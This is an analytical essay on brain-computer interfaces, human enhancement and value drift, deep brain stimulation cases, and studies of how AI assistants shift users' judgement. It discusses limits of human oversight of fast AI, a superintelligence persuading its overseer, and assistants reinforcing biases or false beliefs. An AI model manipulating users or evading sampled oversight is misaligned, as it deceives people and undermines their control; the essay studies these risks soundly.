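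An implant could outpace its user by acting before the user has decided. The language areas of the brain may prepare several words before a person settles on one, and the motor cortex may prepare a movement that the person then cancels. Software that sent out every candidate would have a higher output, but neither a court nor a friend should accept the extra words as the user's statements. If the user has to confirm each one, the system slows to the speed of confirmation. An accountable principal is therefore limited by how fast they can decide and confirm, and no BCI has been shown to raise that rate.

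### One instruction for many choices

If an AI made 1,000 yes-or-no choices a second, and each could equally well go either way from its user's point of view, each would take 1 bit to settle. A user who supplied 10 bits a second could settle 10 of them individually, or 1 per cent, and one who supplied 50 bits a second could settle 5 per cent. The machine, or whoever built it, would determine the rest.

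But few people direct anything this way. Someone selling a flat can tell her agent to refuse every offer below £300,000, and the agent can then turn down any number of offers without consulting her. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralysed woman who controls a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words, such as "sip beer", while the robot works out the movements. Jiang points out that bodies already work like this. A person solving a Rubik's cube decides only which face to turn, and practised routines in the brain and spinal cord control the grip, the force and the joints.

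A user also has to supply less information if the machine can predict her choices well. If it predicts each one with 99.9 per cent accuracy, only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty remain per choice, or about 11 bits for 1,000 choices. She could accept most of the predictions and name the exceptions. Picking out one choice from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, or roughly a second of her time.

She has to find an exception before she can name it, and she cannot read 1,000 choices a second. Under Touchette and Lloyd's limit, each bit she observes allows her at most one extra bit of control. The machine could show her only the cases it flags as doubtful, but then she would miss any mistakes it didn't flag.

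Random checks partly solve this problem. If she examines 300 random past choices and all of them followed her instruction, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the machine breaks it less than once in 100 choices. She does not need a larger sample for a faster machine. However, a machine that broke the instruction once in 1,000 choices would pass this check about 74 per cent of the time, and at 1,000 choices a second it would break the instruction about once a second. Sampling works well for frequent, minor faults but badly for rare, disastrous ones, which need a barrier that the machine cannot cross whatever it decides.

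The bottleneck argument shows that a person could not approve everything a fast machine does. It does not rule out directing the machine by general instructions, which is how people have always managed agents who know more or work faster than they do. An instruction needs few bits because the agent fills in the details from what it already knows. The person therefore depends on how the agent fills them in, and a higher-bandwidth connection to the brain would help with that only if the person had more to say.

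### Extra brain tissue and cyborg horses

If the brain is the slow part, one response is to enlarge it. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compared three ways to do this in theory: a BCI, a brain organoid (a small piece of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells), and both together. Kitamura judged each option by how much information it could process and by its risks to the person's identity and to genuine consent.

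In this model, an interface alone is not enough to compete with advanced AI. Organoids offer more room for growth, but the risk to identity increases as the person gains tissue, so Kitamura favours combining the two as a compromise. The model contains no measured data. Its ranking depends on assumptions about how the capacity of each method would grow, and nobody has yet enlarged a person's intelligence with an organoid. The model is therefore more useful for describing the trade-off than for forecasting. Adding enough tissue to keep up with a machine might also change what the person wants.

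Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" to the title question of *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year the Ford Model T was introduced. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, they argue, but engineers would not have built one before the car or at around the same time.

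A machine's designers can choose its materials and start again when a design fails, but anyone who improves a brain has to work with the one that is there. Screens already deliver words to the brain quickly, so to improve on them, an implant would have to fit new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, in a format that scientists are far from understanding. Jiang similarly argues that a pattern copied from one pianist's brain would not suit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting errors, so brain stimulation might speed up practice but could hardly replace it.

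Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a partial understanding of the brain's format might help AI researchers before it helped patients. They also say that if a person learned to download experiences and run ten computers by thought, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

This argument is persuasive about competition, although it assumes that AI progress continues without restraint. It is less decisive about control, since a rider can steer a horse that is much faster than she is. But a superintelligence, unlike a horse, might be able to persuade her to change course, and a faster connection to her brain would give it another way to try. Yudkowsky and Soares still want people to augment themselves, in the hope that smarter people would find a way out of the danger rather than keep pace with AI.

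## Whether an enhanced human mind keeps its values

Smarter people might find a way to avoid the danger from AI, but only if they still wanted to. Enhancement that made someone more intelligent could also change what they cared about, perhaps without them or anyone else noticing. Nobody has enhanced a healthy person enough to test this, so the closest human evidence comes from patients, mostly with Parkinson's disease, whose treatment altered their mood or impulses.

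### Starting with a decent person

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how to give a superintelligence motives that are safe for people. Designers could write the motives as rules, build a system whose motives keep it within a narrow task, or give it a procedure for working out what people would want. His fourth option, which he called augmentation, starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives, most obviously a person's, and makes it more capable until it is superintelligent.

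Augmentation is attractive because nobody has to put human values into words. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, gives the example of a robot that must never let anyone come to harm, and so might put everybody into a coma. A decent person would know that this was not the point of the rule. Danaher also explains that we might have no choice but to use augmentation, because if it were the only route to superintelligence, it would also be the only way to select the motives. If AI reaches superintelligence first, the option disappears. AI has advanced much faster than augmentation since 2014, so augmentation will probably come too late to determine the motives of the first superintelligence.

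It also needs four things to be true:

1. Somebody has good enough motives to start with.
2. The people who choose the candidate can recognise that person.
3. Motives that are good enough in someone with ordinary powers are still good enough in someone with enormous ones.
4. Enhancement leaves those motives intact.

Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence with human values would be as unsafe as a typical person, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could be safely enhanced. Careful selection might find someone better than typical, but the evidence of their decency would come from a life in which other people could restrain them. Danaher thinks it might be wonderful to enhance a Florence Nightingale and nightmarish to enhance a Hitler, since enhancement could exaggerate existing flaws. Most candidates would be harder to judge than either. A kind but slightly overconfident hospital manager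 does little damage while her colleagues can overrule her. If nobody could follow her reasoning after enhancement, her overconfidence might matter more than her kindness.

Enhancement might also corrupt good motives. In Danaher's example, a super-rational person becomes an anti-natalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring new people into existence, and decides that human extinction would be best. This conclusion could come from damaged judgement or follow logically from something the person had always believed, and people of ordinary intelligence might be unable to tell which. In either case, those who chose the candidate for being decent would not get the outcome they had hoped for.

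Gradual change would be especially hard to catch. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each round of enhancement preserves 98 per cent of what a person cares about, and that a test can detect a loss of 5 per cent or more. If the testers compare each version with the one before, no round ever fails. After 50 rounds, though, only

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

or about 36 per cent of the original values are left. If they compare each version with the original person, they detect the change in the third round. But a much more intelligent person might also know which answers the testers wanted, so even a comparison with the original would become less reliable as the enhancement succeeded.

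### Smarter people to solve alignment

A more modest proposal is to augment people so that they can solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares support this, although they think augmentation technology is at a very early stage and is "no substitute for putting a halt to AI R&D".

Supporters argue that a biological mind would probably improve more slowly than software. An enhanced person might be merely very clever for years, with time to think about what to do next and notice anything going wrong. Their feelings and experiences would also probably remain closer to other people's than a machine's would.

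This proposal also relies less on anyone's motives than Bostrom's does. An augmented researcher needs no power over other people, because she can give them a design or a proof to check, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one. But if augmented researchers also had to write the formal definition of safety, their values would matter again.

Critics reply that the plan replaces one alignment problem with another. Enhancement might change a person more than any drug does, and nobody knows how to ensure that their character survives. Having enhanced people check each other would help only if they had changed in different ways. If the same procedure made them all slightly more reckless, they might all fail to notice. Unenhanced reviewers would be a better safeguard, as long as they could follow the work. Enhanced people's greater intelligence could also speed up the development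 of AI.

Time is a more serious difficulty, because the researchers this plan needs do not exist yet. Slow augmentation methods might have time to work if AI development halted for a long period, but probably not otherwise, so the plan depends more on the halt than on the augmentation.

### Minds that operators can copy and edit

Brain emulation is the extreme case. An accurate emulation would begin with all of one person's motives, which seems ideal for Bostrom's strategy. But its operators could then do things to it that nobody can do to a person.

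If someone carefully vetted one person and made a million copies of that person's mind, every copy would have any fault the vetting had missed. The copies would not stay the same, either. Yampolskiy observes that the values of a person and their clone would start to diverge as soon as the two had different experiences.

Operators could also run an emulation faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through about 2.7 years in a day and 82 years in a month. Between monthly conversations with a supervisor, it could change its mind as much as a person normally does in a lifetime.

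Editing would be even more worrying. An operator could try a different small change on each of 1,000 copies, ask each copy whether it objected, and keep one that did not. That copy might sincerely approve of the change, but its approval would not be evidence that the change was good.

Values could also shift through selection, without any editing. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is unusually willing to work without rest and to let its operators delete it. If the operators favour such copies, and the ratio of these copies to the others doubles each round, the willing copies make up just over half of the population after ten rounds and 99.9 per cent after 20. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), argued that such pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups might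 override human values, but might also make some global coordination problems easier to solve.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded that the risk from brain emulation depends on computer security and the order in which technologies arrive. They thought emulation would be safer if it came early, because slow computers would make its effects more gradual, and more destabilising if computing power was easy to steal. Computers have since become much faster, while human brain emulation is still far off, so by their argument the risk is now greater.

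One advantage of emulation is that operators could store the original and wake it later to ask what it thought of its successors. It might not understand all of their reasons, but it could at least say whether it still recognised their aims as its own.

### The wishes of an improved humanity

Another approach would leave people as they are and have an AI work out what they would want if they were wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. It would rely on these wishes where they agreed.

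Yampolskiy argues that a much-improved humanity would not want what people alive today want, so an AI that acted on the improved humanity's wishes would replace present people's values. He likewise thinks genetic enhancement and uploading would replace humanity with "essentially a different species of Homo". He compares people in the care of a friendly superintelligence to babies, whose parents look after them well but do not leave them in charge.

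The objection has some force. Suppose a father correctly predicts that his ten-year-old daughter will love opera when she is 40. He still wrongs her if he throws away her football boots now and buys her a season ticket to the opera.

But not every change in what people want replaces their values. If a woman stops giving to a charity because she learns that it wastes the money, she is acting on the same values with better information. People's present wishes are also incomplete. Yampolskiy himself quotes the philosopher Magnus Vinding's view that one person's current preferences could not determine very precisely what kind of world they would want. Some of the improved wishes would therefore fill gaps instead of replacing existing wishes.

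A better test separates growth that a person endorses from change that others impose on them. Someone endorses a change if they know roughly what it involves, can refuse or stop it, and would still accept it after learning what caused it. A medical student who comes to care more about strangers passes the test, because she chose the training and the change came from patients she met and reasons she could examine. Brainwashing fails the test. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) discusses a good person brainwashed into doing something bad. That person acts intentionally, on beliefs and desires she really has, so sincerity does not show that a person's wants are their own.

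It is better to have a person's approval both before and after a change. Approval beforehand is limited by what they can foresee, and approval afterwards proves little if the change itself produced it, as with the edited copy. Even with both, each of ten successive versions of a person might approve of the next, while the first would be horrified by the tenth. This can also happen in an ordinary life, and nobody gives a 20-year-old a veto over who they will be at 60, but ordinary ageing does not give anyone the powers of a superintelligence.

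People can also endorse a change in general but not want it on a particular day. Richter discusses a fictional woman with a closed-loop stimulator for depression. She wants it to lift her mood, but it would be normal for her to feel sad at a funeral, and a device that measures only her brain cannot detect that she is at one.

Yudkowsky's formula does give present people some say, because the AI has to improve their wishes in the way they would want. But they would not have gone through the growth themselves. Most of Yampolskiy's objection would disappear if the AI told them what it expected them to want eventually and let them decide. If it instead acted at once on conclusions they had not yet reached, the objection would still apply, even if the conclusions were right.

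### What brain stimulation does to mood and impulses

Deep brain stimulation offers some evidence on whether an implant can change what a person wants, because doctors can adjust the current and see how the patient changes. In Parkinson's disease, they often stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, which is involved in movement but also connects to circuits for mood and motivation.

Patients do not always notice the effects of stimulation. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with no history of mood disorders whose movement improved dramatically after surgery. Neither complained of side effects, but their families reported harmful behaviour typical of hypomania, a milder form of mania. The behaviour stopped when doctors readjusted the settings. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D’Sa, 2025) explains that patients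 often cannot separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because the two blend into one seemingly coherent story. Richter quotes other patients who did notice a change and said after surgery that they felt like "a robot" or "an electric doll".

Such cases show that stimulation can alter a person's mood without their knowing it, but not how often this happens. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024), a systematic review, lists depression, mania, psychosis, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and hypersexuality among the most common psychiatric problems, and concludes that they remain poorly understood.

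The effects of the implant are especially hard to separate from those of the drugs. Many people with Parkinson's disease have impulse-control problems, such as compulsive eating, shopping or gambling, without any stimulation. In a Brazilian study from May 2026, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, 42 of 90 patients (47 per cent) had such symptoms. Half of the 42 reported binge eating, and a third reported compulsive buying. The symptoms were associated with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine. The study used a screening questionnaire, so the share of patients with a disorder may be lower than the share with symptoms.

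Stimulation often allows doctors to reduce these drugs, and impulse-control problems may then improve. According to *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, a review from March 2026, some patients recover after surgery while others develop addictive behaviour for the first time. One 12-month study found no significant long-term difference between patients with and without implants, and lower doses of medication explained most of the early improvement. Stimulation appears to make people decide faster. Computational models suggest that it mainly affects how quickly people respond, while the drugs affect how they weigh rewards and risks. If so, the drugs may influence what these patients want more than the implant does.

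The evidence on personality is also weak. Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, compared 23 patients who had both stimulation and medication with 23 who had medication alone and 23 people without the disease. Of five broad personality traits, only extraversion differed significantly between the two patient groups, with an average score of 23.0 with stimulation and 27.6 with medication alone. The average was 29.8 in people without the disease. Arten and Hamdan conclude that stimulation had no significant effect on personality.

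Their study cannot establish whether that is true. It did not measure anyone before surgery, and the patients with implants had been ill for an average of 17 years, compared with 8.7 years for the others. The patients with implants also had more symptoms of depression, which could make people less outgoing with or without an implant. With only 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small change, or a large one in two or three patients.

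Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, argue that the ethical debate about deep brain stimulation has gone beyond the evidence. After searching more than 1,535 articles, they found that theoretical papers about changes to personality, identity and autonomy had multiplied, while studies of patients that could support the claims were scarce. Such claims could do harm, because a patient might refuse a useful treatment for fear of becoming someone else. Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, had earlier warned against denying that mental side effects occur, though he acknowledged that large studies at experienced centres tended to find less severe ones.

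Gilbert and colleagues are right about frequency, because a few striking cases cannot show how common these changes are. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a change is possible, especially if it comes and goes with the implant's settings. None of these studies included healthy people with implants, whose risks might be lower or higher.

A change in personality may also be what a patient wants. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* points out that psychiatric treatment may aim to alter values or beliefs that belong to the illness, and that patients disagree about whether their symptoms are part of who they are. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, weaker compulsions may leave people freer to act on their own desires, according to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023). The size of a change therefore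 does not show whether it was harmful, so researchers also have to ask whether and when the patient endorses it.

### A choice between mania and immobility

In one Dutch case, the patient's answer could have depended on the settings of his implant. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a man of 62 who was admitted to hospital three years after he received electrodes for Parkinson's disease. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but he moved so poorly that he was bedridden. They could not find a setting that preserved both his judgement and his movement.

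The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a severe disability, or receive stimulation and live in a psychiatric ward with mania and reasonable movement. His doctors judged that, with the stimulation off, he was competent to decide. In that state he chose the stimulation and the ward, and he was legally committed in accordance with his wishes.

The doctors judged consent by mental competence. In England and Wales, for example, patients are legally competent if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. By that standard, the man's consent counted when he was unstimulated but not when he was manic. The philosopher Walter Glannon, whom Richter quotes, saw a paradox in this, because an autonomous decision would deprive the patient of his autonomy, including his capacity to choose later whether to continue.

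But his doctors could have revisited the decision by turning the stimulation down from time to time and asking him again, though this would have left him immobile for some hours.

Kraemer (2013), in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, argued that doctors should also consider which state feels authentic to the patient. Perhaps the man chose stimulation because he felt more like himself with it. Richter objects that this is speculation without the patient's account. He might simply have preferred walking to lying in bed, and thought it worth the mania. *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014) disputes Kraemer's division of the question into two separate principles.

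Competence settles nothing when the patient is competent in both states but wants different things. Meier and D'Sa imagine a woman called Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she rejects a difficult operation that might remove the cancer. With it off, she feels more confident about having the operation. She understands the options equally well each time. They suggest asking patients like her in both states, and they compare five ways to handle a conflict:

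| Decision to follow | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The one from the device's usual state | The usual state may change after the treatment |
| The latest | It may come from a state in which the patient spends little time |
| The earliest | The patient has had least time to think, and the law lets competent patients change their minds |
| One that follows a review of the reasons the patient gave in the other state | The patient has no neutral state in which to compare them, and the process takes a lot of time |
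| One that stays the same in both states, after doctors redesign the options | There may be no such option, or the patient may have little real choice left |

Meier and D'Sa do not choose between a person's preferences with an implant on and with it off, because choosing would require a settled theory of what makes a preference authentic. They add that an implant can become part of someone's identity, so the preference with it on may be the authentic one.

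Asking the patient to consider both sets of reasons seems the best of the five when there is time, because the patient in each state can respond to the reasons given in the other. If the patient reaches the same decision in both states, there is good reason to trust it. This would not have helped the Dutch patient, who lacked insight when he was manic. Redesigning the options would not have helped him much either, because his doctors had already looked for a middle setting and found none.

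These tests could produce a different result for an augmented person. The Dutch patient was more competent in his unaltered state, but enhancement is supposed to make a person more competent in the altered state. A competence test would tend to favour the enhanced person, even if the enhancement had changed their values. The usual-state and latest-decision rules would also favour them if the device was always on. Following the earliest decision would protect the original person's values, but it would bind the enhanced person to the wishes of someone less well informed.

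One possible compromise is for the patient to write instructions before the procedure. Richter thinks this could help if the patient later became untreatably manic. But if only the patient's personality had changed, Richter thinks removing the device against their present wishes would be too intrusive, even if they had asked for that in advance. Families might notice changes that the patient misses, but *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections* (2017) warns that patients may feel alienated if others try to impose values on them.

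Richter's view is persuasive when the decision mainly affects the patient. A competent person should not have to undergo brain surgery because their earlier self would have disliked who they became. The view is less persuasive for Bostrom's strategy, in which other people would accept someone's enormous power because of the values that person had at the start. Those people would have good reason to make regular comparisons with the original values a condition of the enhancement. Meier and D'Sa would not let clinicians insist that a competent patient change their settings, so the candidate would have to agree to this beforehand.

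Such comparisons are easiest when someone can switch the enhancement off. Most effects of deep brain stimulation on the mind fade within hours of switching it off, though never completely, because the patient remembers what happened and the electrodes leave scars. Meier and D'Sa warn that some effects might become permanent after long use. A genetic change or extra brain tissue might be impossible to switch off, and then the only record of the original person's wishes would be what they had said or written beforehand.

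## How AI assistants change the judgement of people who rely on them

Brain stimulation can alter a patient's mood without the patient noticing, but it requires surgery. An AI assistant can influence people's judgement through ordinary conversation. Most of the evidence for this influence comes from healthy people using existing software, although many of the experiments are short.

A person and an AI assistant can form a coupled system without an implant. Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to answer an angry message from her sister. She sends the reply it drafts, pastes in her sister's response and asks what to do next. By the third round, the assistant is advising her on a quarrel it helped to shape, and she may be relying on a view of her sister that it gave her when she judges its advice.

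An AI assistant adapts to its users in two ways. Within a conversation, it bases each new answer on the previous exchanges, including the suggestions the user accepted. Over a longer period, developers use people's ratings to train new versions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, in which developers train a "preference model" to predict which responses people like and then use its scores to train the assistant. The responses users approve of today can therefore influence what everyone is offered later. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases can reinforce each other, which in vulnerable users may strengthen harmful beliefs and deepen isolation.

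### When a tool counts as part of someone's thinking

If an assistant were part of its user's mind, worrying about its influence on the user might seem odd. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the brain. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in his notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it holds some of his beliefs.

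Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto's notebook, unlike most objects, is part of his mind because he consults it constantly, can get at the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this was necessary. For many people, an assistant on a phone already meets the first two conditions. It usually fails the condition of earlier acceptance, because its answers are new to the user.

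The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that being closely connected to a thinking process does not make something part of it. A singer adjusts to the echo in a hall, and the echo depends on the singer, but the hall is not part of the singer's voice. Defenders of the extended mind reply that whether something is part of a thinking process depends on its role, not its location.

Whether or not an assistant counts as part of its user's mind, a company can update it overnight, which no company can do to a person's own memory, however misleading that memory may be. Automatic trust, one proposed condition for counting an assistant as part of the mind, also makes it harder for users to stay in control. The less they check the assistant, the better it meets the condition, and the less able they are to notice when it has gone wrong.

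### Learning a machine's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people adopt a machine's errors. The researchers briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers then gave that answer for about 65 per cent of new sets.

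The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced the 3-point bias exactly. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, its output was "more sad" every time, because nothing else in the data helped predict the answer.

Next, another 50 people judged 300 sets each. They gave an answer, saw the network's and could then change their own. When the network disagreed, they switched 33 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in a separate group who saw other people's answers. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" also rose, from 49.9 per cent before they had seen any of the network's answers to an average of 56.3 per cent afterwards, and reached 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. The average rise was 0.84 standard deviations,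 which is usually considered large. The group who saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

In shared control, a machine can pull a device away from what its user commands. In this experiment, the machine changed the command.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they sent the bias round the loop only once, without retraining the network on the last group's answers. A simple model shows what further rounds might do. Let *h* be the human bias, *g* the factor by which the machine multiplies it, and *k* the fraction of the gap by which people move towards the machine:

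$$h_{t+1} = h_t + k\,(g\,h_t - h_t)$$

In the experiment, a bias of 3 points became 15, so *g* was about 5. If *k* were 0.1, a 3-point bias would grow to about 16 points in five rounds. With an accurate machine, *g* would be 0 and the bias would shrink to 1.8 points over the same five rounds. Real biases could not keep growing at that rate, and people also correct themselves. Participants who began with a slight bias lost it after some practice on their own.

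A second experiment tested accurate and biased algorithms on the same 120 people, who estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised the average bias in their own estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points, a small effect (0.28 standard deviations). An accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not have copied it. They believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the measured influence was equal.

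The effect also appeared with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, those who saw such pictures became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager, while those who saw abstract patterns did not.

### Accepting wrong answers

Someone can also accept a machine's error on a single question without learning any lasting bias. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, as part of one's own reasoning.

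Three experiments with 1,372 people in total used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

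The first experiment involved 359 people. Those without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone.

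The 80 per cent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have made the same mistake unaided. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, and participants opened the chat for 53 per cent of those puzzles. If the advice affected only people who opened the chat, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 per cent of consultations. Participants had reason to trust the chatbot, because good assistants solve puzzles like these easily and nobody had told them that this one would often be wrong.

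Access to the chatbot helped on average. If it was right half the time, people with access would get about 51 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 46 per cent for people without it. On these figures, the chatbot would have to be wrong almost two-thirds of the time before people did better without it. But an average can hide a serious problem, because someone whose job is to catch a machine's errors is needed when the machine is wrong.

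In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate overall, but did not clearly make them worse at telling good advice from bad. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether their answer was right. These participants still accepted most of the wrong advice, but they rejected 42 per cent of it, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback made the difference.

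Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. An enhancement that improved reasoning might therefore give some protection, although nobody has tested this.

### Detection rates after routine AI use

Relying on a machine might also leave people less able to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI help. The researchers compared only the unaided examinations, in about the three months before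 and the three months after the centres introduced AI.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided examinations before they began using AI assistance, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first. The patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded, and the doctors may have been more rushed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also points out that the doctors found about as many advanced growths as before,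 which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to forget how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and attentive when the AI was off. If so, they might recover quickly, but until then their patients would be no better off than if the doctors had lost the skill.

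By contrast, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that the detection rate in examinations without AI did not decline after AI arrived at one centre, and that doctors who had been good at finding adenomas remained so. This study, which covered 4,712 patients over three years, was also observational, but it was longer and larger. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on an American study of more than 334,000 examinations. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at centres that received AI devices and fell slightly elsewhere. The rise is good for patients, but it does not show how well the doctors would do without the devices.

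### Hints and answers

Randomised trials can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes over time. In the 2026 trials, the results depend largely on what people ask the AI to do.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people. In the first, people practised fractions with or without an AI assistant, then everyone did three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these problems, compared with 74 per cent for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weaker participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers, which made the comparison unfair. The second trial excluded people based on a test they took without AI at the start. Among the 585 people who remained, those who had used AI solved 71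 per cent and the others 77 per cent, a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations.

Most of the harm was among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had no AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted answers may have been less motivated to begin with, although their starting scores were similar.

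The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had a similar result. People asked for more help when it cost them less, but how well they later did without help was more closely related to how much they still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked.

In other trials, using AI improved people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several. In Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant for explanations gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise expressing empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and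 their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

Bastani and colleagues provide stronger evidence that design matters, because they randomly assigned about 1,000 school pupils to different versions of a mathematics tutor. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered scores by 17 per cent in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not detectably lower exam scores.

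Telling people how much they rely on an AI assistant may protect their learning without withholding answers. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 participants could get full answers whenever they asked. Some also saw regular messages about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of success in a later unaided test by half. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem to about 60 per cent. Awarding more points for working with less help had no detectable effect.

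But more effort is not always better. In another trial that Fan reviews, students who received only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than those the AI told what to change.

AI therefore seems most likely to improve unaided judgement when it is accurate, leaves some of the thinking to the person and gives them a way to find out when they are wrong. Most trials tested people soon after they used AI, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that results from brief use do not establish a lasting loss of skill. One exception in Fan's review is a 120-person trial in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

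### Patterns in real conversations

Losing a skill does not always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They were more concerned with whether assistants lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt values that are not their own, or act in ways that do not reflect their values. To find out how often this might happen, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

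One AI model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of risk:

| Risk | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's view of right and wrong |
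| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

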